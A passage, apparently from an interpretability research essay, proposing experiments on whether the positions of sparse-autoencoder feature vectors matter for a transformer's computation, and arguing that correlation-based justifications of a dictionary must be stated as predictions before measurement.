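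A second experiment could test whether positions matter for computation. One could freeze a dictionary, as Franco and colleagues did in their toy experiment, and train the later layers on a task. One could then swap the vectors among the features, which leaves F unchanged, and train again. If the second network did worse, the original positions would have helped with the task in a way that F does not reflect.

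The predictions have to come first, because correlations chosen after the fact can justify any dictionary. Take any W whose vectors span the space, and suppose that the feature strengths have the covariance matrix

WᵀF⁻¹W

The matrix WᵀF⁻¹W is a projection, so strengths f that vary only within its range satisfy WᵀF⁻¹Wf = f. Reading each feature i with F⁻¹wᵢ then recovers every strength without error. Even the 45-degree cone, which has a tightness ratio of 384, allows perfect recovery for some set of correlations. A covariance matrix for 24,576 features has about 302 million free entries, while the spectrum to be explained has 768 eigenvalues. We therefore can't derive any prediction from the claim that a dictionary suits its features' correlations until those correlations have been measured.

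The claim that positions carry further structure is similarly hard to test, because any cosine that a packing model fails to predict could count in its favour, including one caused by errors in the SAE. To be testable, the claim has to specify the structure in advance, as is possible for the days of the week, and predict what the transformer could no longer do without it.
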